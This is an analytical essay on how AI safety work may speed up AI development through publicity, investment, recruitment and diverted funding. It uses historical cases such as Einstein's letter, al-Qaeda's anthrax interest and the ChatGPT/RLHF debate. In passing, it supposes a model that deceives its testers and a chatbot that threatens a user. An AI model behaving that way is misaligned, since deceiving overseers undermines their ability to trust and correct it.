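# How AI safety work may speed up AI development through hype, talent and investment

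## What counts as a non-technical effect on AI progress

AI safety work aims to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, as well as public warnings about the dangers of AI, courses and fellowships for new researchers, and the grants that pay for all of these. Some people in the field worry that this work brings powerful AI closer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warns that attempts to pursue safety agendas "can sometimes hasten the onset of AI risks".

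The simplest way for AI safety work to speed up AI development is for a safety researcher to find a method that turns out to make models better in general. That effect is technical, while a non-technical effect speeds up development without contributing a method. For example, a warning about AI may convince an investor that AI is worth funding, a graduate of a safety fellowship may take a job building stronger models, or people who fear AI may start an AI company.

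Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls a system more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or if it keeps the same average performance over a wider set. Capabilities work aims to make systems more capable. Safety work has a different aim, but its effects can overlap with those of capabilities work.

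Guest and colleagues care about how fast safeguards improve relative to potentially dangerous capabilities, so they don't treat faster progress as automatically bad. A safety project that speeds up both can still be worthwhile, but it backfires if it speeds up the dangerous capabilities more than the safeguards.

### Two safety papers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of a safety technique that also makes models better. People compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers have used RLHF to make models refuse harmful requests and to make them better at summarising text. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the overlap by saying that "users prefer smarter models", so a model that learns to please users across many tasks will tend to become more capable.

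They call this kind of side effect a capabilities externality and explain it with three imaginary models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a higher score on some measure of safety. Model B gets the higher score and is otherwise no more capable than A. Model C also gets the higher score but is more capable generally, and that extra capability is the externality. The term applies equally well to effects outside the model, so it can mean any acceleration of AI capabilities that is a side effect of safety work.

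Suppose a safety researcher publishes a paper showing that a current model deceived its testers in an elaborate way. Nothing in the paper would help anyone train a better model, but a newspaper covers it, and an investor who reads the story concludes that systems this cunning will soon be worth a great deal of money. She puts $50 million into a company that trains them, and the company runs experiments it could not afford before. This is also a capability externality, but a diffuse one, because it works through other people's beliefs, money, careers or organisations rather than through a technical idea.

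To check for side effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure whether a new safety method also raises scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. This could catch the side effects of RLHF but not those of the invented paper, because publishing that paper doesn't change the model.

### From a piece of safety work to faster progress

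A non-technical effect on AI progress requires three steps. First, a piece of safety work changes what someone believes or is able to do. That person then redirects money, their own labour or a whole organisation. Finally, the extra resources make AI capabilities advance sooner. If any step fails, the work does not speed up AI progress in this way.

Publicity often fails at the first step toward speeding up AI development. Readers may dismiss a warning, or learn nothing from it because they already believe that AI is very powerful. Some will believe it and decide to keep their money out of AI.

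New enthusiasm for AI among investors may not increase spending on AI research. Investors may sell shares in one AI company to buy shares in another, which brings no new money into the industry as a whole. New money may also go to something other than research, since AI companies spend heavily on running the models customers already use.

Training and recruitment usually change what people can do. This speeds up capabilities only if those people leave safety work for a capabilities team they would not have joined without the training.

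Founding a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, visibly moves people and money, but how much this speeds up AI progress is uncertain. The new lab hires researchers and buys chips that existing labs would otherwise have used, so the field may gain much less than the new lab produces.

Even when fresh money does reach research, it buys less than proportional speed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that progress before 2030 could slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, and an investor's cheque does not quickly relieve either. The economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts a number on diminishing returns. In its calibration the pace of progress is

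pace = P × √C

where C is the computing power that goes into research and P is the productivity of research at the current level of capability. Because of the square root, a company must quadruple its research computing to double its pace, and one per cent more computing adds only half a per cent.

In the model, going from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top experts in every scientific field takes 18 months if nobody holds back. By the same formula, one per cent more research computing throughout that period would shorten it by a little under two days. This is a timeline shift, meaning how much sooner or later a given level of capability arrives because of some act. The square root in the formula is an assumption, so the two-day figure only illustrates the arithmetic.

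### What would have happened anyway

At each step, it also matters what people would have done without the safety work. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 lives. If she had turned down the job, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved most of the same patients. Her counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her, is therefore smaller than 100 lives. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon anyway.

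The investor in the invented case is replaceable in the same way. If she would have put the same $50 million into the same company three months later, after its next product launch, the safety paper only brought the money forward by three months. If she would otherwise have bought office buildings, the paper moved the whole sum into AI, although a rival investor might have filled the gap in the company's funding round if she hadn't invested.

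80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* makes the general point that replaceability tends to be high where many people are already trying to do the same thing. Capabilities research is very crowded. The argument is easy to overuse, though, and 80,000 Hours came to put less weight on it, partly because an employer who cannot get a skilled candidate often leaves the post empty. That gives some reason to expect people to be harder to replace than money, since $50 million is equally useful from any investor, but a company that loses a rare researcher may find nobody comparable.

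### Four mechanisms

Guest and colleagues list four ways alignment efforts might accelerate the development of more capable AI. They count funding and institutional support as alignment efforts, along with technical research.

One mechanism is that alignment makes existing systems more useful. RLHF made GPT-4, a 2023 model from the company OpenAI, more useful to its customers, and customers pay more for a useful product, giving the developer more to spend on its next model. A successful product also spurs competitors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Useful systems can also help with research on their successors, and a developer that considers its system less risky will feel comfortable deploying it more widely. This mechanism is partly technical because it begins with an improvement to the system, but much of the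 later acceleration comes through the diffuse effects of revenue and rivals' decisions.

Alignment research can also produce insights that capabilities researchers use. For example, the developers of a method for letting models handle longer texts wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. This is a technical effect. Guest and colleagues would be surprised if it were a major one, because so many people are already deliberately looking for such insights.

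The diversion of resources is a more diffuse effect. A researcher who wants to advance capabilities can describe a project as safety work and win a grant that the funder intended for reducing risk. This need not involve dishonesty, because many projects serve both purposes and reasonable people disagree about which one dominates. Both kinds of work also require the same chips and machine learning expertise. Guest and colleagues think diversion is especially likely when a large programme funds safety work under a broad or vague definition.

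The remaining mechanism, raised interest in powerful AI, is the most diffuse of the four. Arguments that AI could be very dangerous usually rest on a claim that it could be very powerful. Some listeners will focus on the power and neglect the danger, perhaps because they fear being left behind while others build powerful AI. Guest and colleagues point out that concern about large-scale risk played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. But they think the effect "on the margin" may be small, since AI's potential power gets much public attention anyway.

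That judgement rests on an argument from replaceability, and they offer no measurement to support it. The argument is persuasive for one more warning when AI is already in the news every day, and it has probably become more persuasive since they wrote in December 2023. It is much weaker for warnings made when few investors or engineers took advanced AI seriously. The three labs they mention all date from before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so warnings could have had a large effect in the past even if they have a small one today.

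### The size of the field and of the industry

Safety work is tiny compared with the industry it might be speeding up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.69 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. That figure includes mergers and acquisitions, where much of the money goes to a company's previous owners and doesn't fund new research. Private investment, such as venture capital, was $344.66 billion.

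Spending on equipment is also very large, but it overlaps with these sums and should not be added to them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together expected capital expenditure of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, Fortune). Much of it is for AI data centres and chips.

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (recruiting, training and supporting people to do safety work). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a dozen or so funders, whose entries total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion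 for 2026. Both totals are imprecise because many entries are best guesses and some of the funders give money to each other. They also exclude what AI companies pay their own safety staff.

The number of people working on AI safety is also small. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that those who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. A broader count that includes nonprofits, university groups and government institutes comes to about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, but it leaves out academics who do similar work under another name.

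In 2025, private investors put about $600 into AI companies for every dollar that these funders gave to safety. At that scale, most investors plainly had reasons of their own, and any influence of safety work would be hard to detect in the totals. Even so, if safety work had caused just one per cent of that year's private investment, that would amount to about $3.4 billion, roughly six times what the listed funders spent on safety.

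## How warnings about AI danger raise belief in AI's power

It is easier to examine what people came to believe after hearing a particular warning, because the effect of a single warning can't be isolated from industry-wide totals.

As Guest and colleagues observed, a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe usually implies that AI is very powerful or soon will be. That power is a reason to get the technology before other people do, even though the danger is a reason to go slowly.

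A reasonable, well-meaning person can hear a warning about AI and act on the power it describes while ignoring the danger. Suppose an investor believes there is a 5 per cent chance that AI ends in disaster. If she stays out of AI, she gives up all the profit she would have made from it, while the risk to the world barely changes because other investors will fund the same companies. She might also believe the warning about what AI will be able to do but expect engineers to make it safe in time. A government can treat the danger itself as a reason to hurry, because it would be terrible for an enemy to have such a dangerous technology first.

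### Attention hazards and criti-hype

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a general version of this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), before the current AI boom. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is an attention hazard, in which the "mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea increases risk, even when the idea is already public.

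He explains that someone who wants to do harm has more methods to choose from than they can investigate. If a country's experts discuss how to defend against viruses, a potential attacker may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. The attacker then knows where to look for a recipe, even though the experts haven't provided one. The better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

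Saying that everybody already knew about the danger is therefore a weak defence of a warning, because an idea can be in published papers for years without anyone with money or power paying attention to it. But silence is not always safer, because a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea suggests that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

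Bostrom applies the worry to his own field, accepting that the study of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) could do more harm than good, although he likes to believe that it helps on balance. He does not estimate how common or serious attention hazards are.

Bostrom's definition doesn't require malice, so it covers cases where true information about AI's potential leads well-meaning people to build something harmful sooner. The concept still needs some adjustment to fit AI, because his attacker is looking for a weapon, while an engineer or investor who hears that AI is powerful usually wants interesting work or a profit.

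The technology scholar Lee Vinsel introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that, in the words of *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), "both needs and feeds the hype" around the technology it attacks. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) gives Vinsel's explanation that critics feed the hype because a technology's dangers look bigger if its abilities do.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* is about AI products that cannot do what their makers promise. Its best example of criti-hype is a warning about software that supposedly reads people's emotions from their faces. US Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. His warning might lead to a ban on using the software at protests, but it would also support the manufacturers' claim that the software works, and so encourage employers and police investigators to buy it for purposes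 the ban didn't cover. According to the paper, there is little scientific support for the idea that software can read emotions this way, so a better criticism would have been that the product doesn't work.

Critics can avoid criti-hype, which involves inflated claims, by describing the technology accurately. In the emotion-reading case, an accurate description would put buyers off. But accuracy doesn't remove an attention hazard, which involves true information, and may make it worse, because a careful, well-evidenced warning is a better guide to what is worth building.

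The concept that fits a given warning depends on how capable AI is at the time. This has changed quickly, so a claim that was hype in 2021 may be accurate in 2026. One warning can also involve both problems. For example, a scientist might correctly warn that AI will be extremely powerful in ten years, and a customer who hears this might wrongly conclude that today's chatbots are nearly that powerful.

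### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

The most famous warning that started a weapons programme is the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin D. Roosevelt in 1939, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, began by writing that uranium might soon become "a new and important source of energy". According to the US Department of Energy's history of the episode, OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, he then wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might also make extremely powerful bombs possible. He believed that the German government was supporting research in this area, and he urged the United States to do the same.

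Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, took the letter to him on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funding, but he changed his mind at breakfast the next morning. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), dated 19 October, Roosevelt wrote that he had convened a board to investigate uranium, with members from the Bureau of Standards, the Army and the Navy. By November the board had recommended that the government buy uranium oxide and pay for more experiments, according to the Library of Congress (2020).

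Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. The Nuclear Museum says there is "no doubt" that it was vital, while Alex Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) points out that Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission from other people, and that the committee he set up achieved little. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon.

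In Wellerstein's account, the real push came from Britain. A committee there called MAUD concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and Britain sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure they understood this. In late 1941 he persuaded Vannevar Bush, a leading American science administrator. Bush and several colleagues took over the uranium work and sped it up, and the full Manhattan Project was under way by late 1942.

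Wellerstein's view is more convincing because for two years the letter produced mostly reports. His account also suggests that alarm alone had little effect on the Americans. They committed serious resources once they believed a bomb was practical. By analogy, a warning that AI might someday be dangerous could do much less to speed up AI development than evidence that a particular kind of system is practical.

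The letter also differs from most warnings about AI because Einstein and Szilard wanted an American programme. Roosevelt did roughly as they asked. The episode shows how a warning can lead to a programme when people fear a rival, but it doesn't show that a plea for caution will backfire.

The fear of a German bomb turned out to be exaggerated. The Nuclear Museum notes that the German programme had little government support and never came close to a bomb, and that by 1945 Szilard was worried about an American bomb instead and was organising a petition among Manhattan Project scientists. Bostrom argues that a country already far superior in conventional weapons may be worse off if it rushes to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have, because its secrets will leak and everyone will end up with more destructive weapons.

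Wellerstein also explains how the letter became so famous. The US government put copies in many early editions of its official history of the bomb project, and people were less likely to criticise the bomb if Einstein, a well-known pacifist, had thought it necessary. A famous warning can therefore get more credit afterwards than it deserves, and this may also be true when the founder of an AI company says that a book or lecture about AI risk set everything in motion.

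### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is a closer match to Bostrom's attention hazard, because the people giving the warning did not want anyone to build the weapon. The main evidence is a message about a book on biological and chemical weapons, which Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, in April 1999. A journalist found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul, which the seller said had been stolen from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reprints part of it. Al-Zawahiri wrote that these weapons were extremely dangerous, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by worrying aloud again and again about how simple they were to make from materials that anyone could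 get.

That impression may have come from a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of this moment reportedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, gave a different explanation. He wrote that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two explanations are compatible, but al-Zawahiri's message is better evidence of what caught his own attention, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent a story about where the idea came from.

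The programme that followed failed. Its budget was between $2,000 and $4,000. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, the Pakistani microbiologist who first worked on it, could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda had to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar when the United States and its allies invaded Afghanistan in late 2001.

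Western officials had therefore drawn al-Qaeda's attention to a real type of weapon while exaggerating how easy it was to make. Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, later wrote a report that Bain and Cirincione (2006) welcomed as a corrective to "pervasive exaggeration of the bioterrorism threat". The case combines an attention hazard with something like criti-hype. The exaggeration may have limited the damage, since people who think a weapon is easy to make may not plan for the difficulty.

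The warnings seem to have changed what al-Qaeda's leaders believed and tried to do, but didn't give them the scientists, money or bacteria they needed. AI companies are in a much better position to act on a new belief because they already employ specialists and can use money from enthusiastic investors to pay for chips and experiments.

### Governments and the fear of losing a race

In a 2023 essay for Undark, the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that warnings about AI could have the same effect on governments that Einstein's letter was meant to have. He suggested that if AI poses an existential risk, American politicians might decide not to let China get there first through "lack of investment or overregulation" at home.

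The best-known warning of this kind is "Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. He argued that it was strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the US government to become deeply involved, in something like a new Manhattan Project. Five months later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

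The order of events is only weak evidence that the essay encouraged a race. Congress created the commission to study rivalry with China, so its members were already inclined to see AI in those terms. The US government had also begun restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, well before the essay appeared. Aschenbrenner may have intensified the rivalry, but he can't have started it. Like Einstein, he recommended that his own side move quickly, so the essay is poor evidence about the effects of warning that everyone should slow down.

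In a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. According to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States seconds later. He adds that she later pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

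If the warning helped weaken the rules, it could speed up AI even if it persuaded no investors. But Kayser-Bril shows only that the speech came before the push for weaker rules. Politicians had other reasons to loosen them, including lobbying and the fear that European companies were falling behind. The same kind of warning also led to a proposal for stricter rules in California, where the nonprofit Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models. Politicians seem to fit warnings about AI into plans they already have, which makes the effect on any one government hard to predict.

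### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. At first it released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the largest one to produce spam and fake news. Many news stories described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse by then.

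OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model probably drew more attention to it than an ordinary release would have, much as the attempted ban on the book *Spycatcher* drew attention to it. Two computer science graduates built their own copy of the full model and released it in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original. People who tried the smaller versions had mixed views of the technology. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace remembers someone trying to get GPT-2 to name the house she lived in. She found the model "hilarious and useless, but also magical and wild".

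In July 2019, soon after OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be misused, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The warning may have helped OpenAI become famous without having much influence on the deal. OpenAI had published samples of GPT-2's writing alongside the warning, and a technically skilled investor could learn more from those samples than from OpenAI's worries about misuse. Microsoft also wanted a large customer for its cloud computing business.

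The 2023 extinction statement is a clearer case, because it didn't accompany a new model. The statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* lists among its signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field. The organisers wanted to publicise the growing number of experts who took severe risks from AI seriously. Because the statement gave no argument or evidence, its influence came almost entirely from who had signed it.

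Some of the press doubted both the danger and the power. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported that the statement had more than 350 signatories and suggested in its headline that the warning "might be more of the same hype". Vice quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called the statement a media stunt that made the signatories' technology look "way more powerful and effective than it is". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that companies were using such statements to draw public attention away from the legality of their systems and the false information those systems produce.

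These reactions show that many readers noticed the implied claim about power but rejected it. Von der Leyen's speech a few months later suggests that other audiences were less sceptical. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies Vinsel's term to an open letter about the dangers of AI. It partly blames journalists for the effect, complaining that the mainstream media repeated the letter's dramatic claims uncritically. A reader who sees only the headline may remember that AI is astonishing but forget what the signatories wanted done about it.

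ChatGPT had come out six months before the statement and had already convinced many investors that AI was valuable. They could use it themselves, which was probably more persuasive than a sentence about extinction, so the statement should not get credit for the investment that followed.

### Whether talk of danger is marketing

Some critics think AI companies encourage these warnings on purpose. In his Undark essay, Calo writes that "Doomsaying is great marketing" because a technology that could end human existence must be important, and a business, government agency or school that doesn't adopt it will fear being left behind. He also thinks distant threats are convenient for the companies because they can respond cheaply to the risk of extinction, with workshops and vague white papers, whereas dealing with biased systems, lost jobs and energy use would be expensive now. But Calo knows many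 of the signatories and thinks most are genuinely concerned.

Kayser-Bril goes further and compares AI companies with cigarette makers. When scientists found that smoking was harmful, the tobacco companies asked for more research and cast doubt on the evidence. In his view, AI executives have a new strategy of drawing attention to huge future dangers so that present harms look small and only the companies seem able to manage the technology. He points out that even the nuclear power industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe. He also notes that executives who signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models did not pause their own work.

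Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more academic version of the charge. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and they argue that alarmist claims about what AI can do win attention, political power and venture capital for the people who make them. Their review is limited evidence for this because it studied the assumptions in academic papers and did not measure these effects. They rely on other authors for the point about money. They also include the investor Marc Andreessen among those who spread such claims, although he has publicly attacked warnings about AI risk and his enthusiasm about AI's power is not a side effect of safety work.

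People who describe warnings about AI danger as marketing may mean that companies invented the risk, that companies profit from talking about it, or that warnings increase interest in AI whatever the speaker's motives, and each claim needs different evidence.

Concern about AI risk predates today's leading AI companies, so they did not invent it. Grace was arguing about the risk in 2009 with a group of about twenty worried people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2016 Grace led a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that the concern came first in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of their book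 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they warned Sam Altman and Elon Musk against starting OpenAI.

It is much more plausible that companies benefit from the warnings. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives are more likely to have noticed a powerful story and used it than to have secretly agreed on a plan. One reader of Grace's post argued that few chief executives would talk about danger if doing so were purely bad for business, yet the leaders of all three big labs do. The reader also saw innocent explanations. People who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely to start AI companies, and an executive who talks about safety may find it easier to hire researchers who care about it.

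Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI labs routinely play down the danger, which one would not expect if extinction were simply a good sales pitch. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy as areas of concern, but not extinction, although he signed the extinction statement that same year. This record suggests that the companies see a disadvantage in talking about extinction to people who could regulate them. They may still be using the risk strategically, since a chief executive might reasonably want investors to hear about the power of AI and legislators to hear about manageable problems.

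Yudkowsky and Soares care most about whether the danger is real, and they are right that motives are irrelevant to that question. A danger is no more or less likely to happen because discussing it is profitable. But their reply doesn't address the side effects of warnings, since a true warning from an honest person can still convince an investor that AI is worth funding.

The claim that warnings increase interest in AI therefore doesn't assume that anyone is cynical, and it matters most for safety researchers who have nothing to sell. Grace's history contains a small piece of evidence. She surveyed experts because she was worried about AI, and her survey became the 16th most discussed academic paper of 2017, by one company's count. She writes that the amount of media attention shocked her. However, much of the interest may have been in when machines would take people's jobs, and a paper can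 be widely discussed without leading anyone to invest.

An experiment could isolate the effect of a warning. Researchers could show professional investors the same description of an AI model and add a warning about its dangers for a randomly chosen half of them. They would then ask everyone how powerful the model seemed, how much of a fixed sum they would put into the company, and how strictly the government should regulate it. They could also vary who gives the warning, because investors might discount one from the company's chief executive but believe the same words from an independent scientist.

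The answers on regulation would matter as much as the answers on money, because a warning that made investors slightly keener but voters much more willing to accept strict rules could slow AI development overall.

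## How safety work draws investment into AI

A product investors can try, or a measurement by someone who isn't selling anything, is more convincing evidence of AI's power than a warning they have to take on trust. Safety work helps produce both kinds of evidence. It can make an AI system behave well enough to sell, and strong sales may persuade investors that AI in general is worth more than they thought. Safety researchers also measure what AI systems can do, and some investors use the results as evidence of progress.

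A few donors who worried about AI put money directly into frontier labs. Safety work can also attract investment in other ways from people with no interest in safety, who have far more money.

### Safety as a selling point

A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, much of which is rude or false. Its developer has to train it further before a bank or a school will pay for it. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because users had got it to post racist messages. Training a model not to do such things is safety work, and it also turns the model into a product the developer can sell.

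Average quality is a poor measure of how much safety training is worth commercially. Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers to 99 questions out of 100, but on the last question one politely declines and the other threatens the user. They would score almost the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but a large company might be willing to release only the polite one. In that case, all of the product's revenue could depend on the safety training.

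Safety work deserves much less credit for drawing investment if the developer could have made an acceptable product another way, such as by hiring people to write thousands of good answers for the model to copy. How well this would have worked was a central question in an argument about ChatGPT in early 2023.

### The argument over ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He had wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. He didn't think he had sped up AI much. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

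Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this was a strange thing to believe right after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

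Habryka also doubted that anyone else would have done the same thing soon, because GPT-3 had been available for a long time and the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years. The longer gap supports his argument, although OpenAI had improved the underlying model considerably in the meantime.

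Christiano thought ChatGPT took off for other reasons. OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users instead of serving software developers, and had made it very easy to try. Most people also hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

As evidence, he compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human ratings only for the later one, and he had seen tests suggesting that it was modestly better. One commenter had run small Turing tests on the earlier model with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. Another, who used the models most days, had noticed a big jump from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 but was much less sure about the jump to text-davinci-003.

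This comparison supports Christiano's argument less than it seems to. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and the commenters disagreed about whether that was a kind of RLHF. If the earlier model was nearly as good, human feedback may still have mattered a lot, and only the more elaborate way of using it would have made little difference.

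Christiano's better argument was that the gap between what people believed about AI and what it could do was bound to close. He expected this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. It came out in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought investors' enthusiasm forward by at most about fifteen weeks, and advanced AI by less, since research would have continued in the meantime. But without ChatGPT's success, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 only to developers, as it had first done with GPT-3, and the public might have taken longer to notice what AI could do.

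Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about John Schulman. Christiano believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have dropped the idea if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. If another safety researcher would have done the same work anyway, the first researcher made little difference individually, but the safety field as a whole may still have made a large one.

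### Where the $10 billion came from

Christiano asked Habryka how much money went into AI and how much that amount could plausibly vary. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023. About $100 billion of this went to start-ups and other new organisations, and the rest was spending inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought investment could differ by about half from one year to another, and that products taking off or failing explained about half of that variation.

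| Habryka's guesses | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation between years (50%) | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Variation due to products (half of that) | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| ChatGPT's $10 billion as a share of the product variation | 20% | 8% |

He thought a share of 8–20 per cent was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years. He soon became more confident and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after Reuters reported that it had the fastest-growing user base on record.

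Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure was unreasonable. He pointed to the other influences on AI investment, including Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he argued, together they would explain far more than all the variation in investment. But he had been assuming a much smaller total investment, and once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he said he was probably happy to agree, since $10 billion would raise a total of $200–500 billion by only 2–5 per cent.

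He then corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). When many independent causes act together, their variances add up but their sizes do not. Christiano's example was a total with a standard deviation of $100 billion, which could come from 100 independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion:

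100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

Each cause in this example accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance. If Habryka's $50–125 billion is also a standard deviation, then ChatGPT's $10 billion accounts for 0.6–4 per cent of the variance due to products, not 8–20 per cent. The $10 billion can therefore be believable even if ChatGPT was much less exceptional than 8–20 per cent would suggest.

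However, the causes of AI investment aren't really independent. Another commenter imagined two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company, so the two effects add up to twice what happened. Microsoft's money and OpenAI's product may have depended on each other in the same way. Christiano's original objection is a useful check on inflated claims, but it can't show that any particular claim is wrong.

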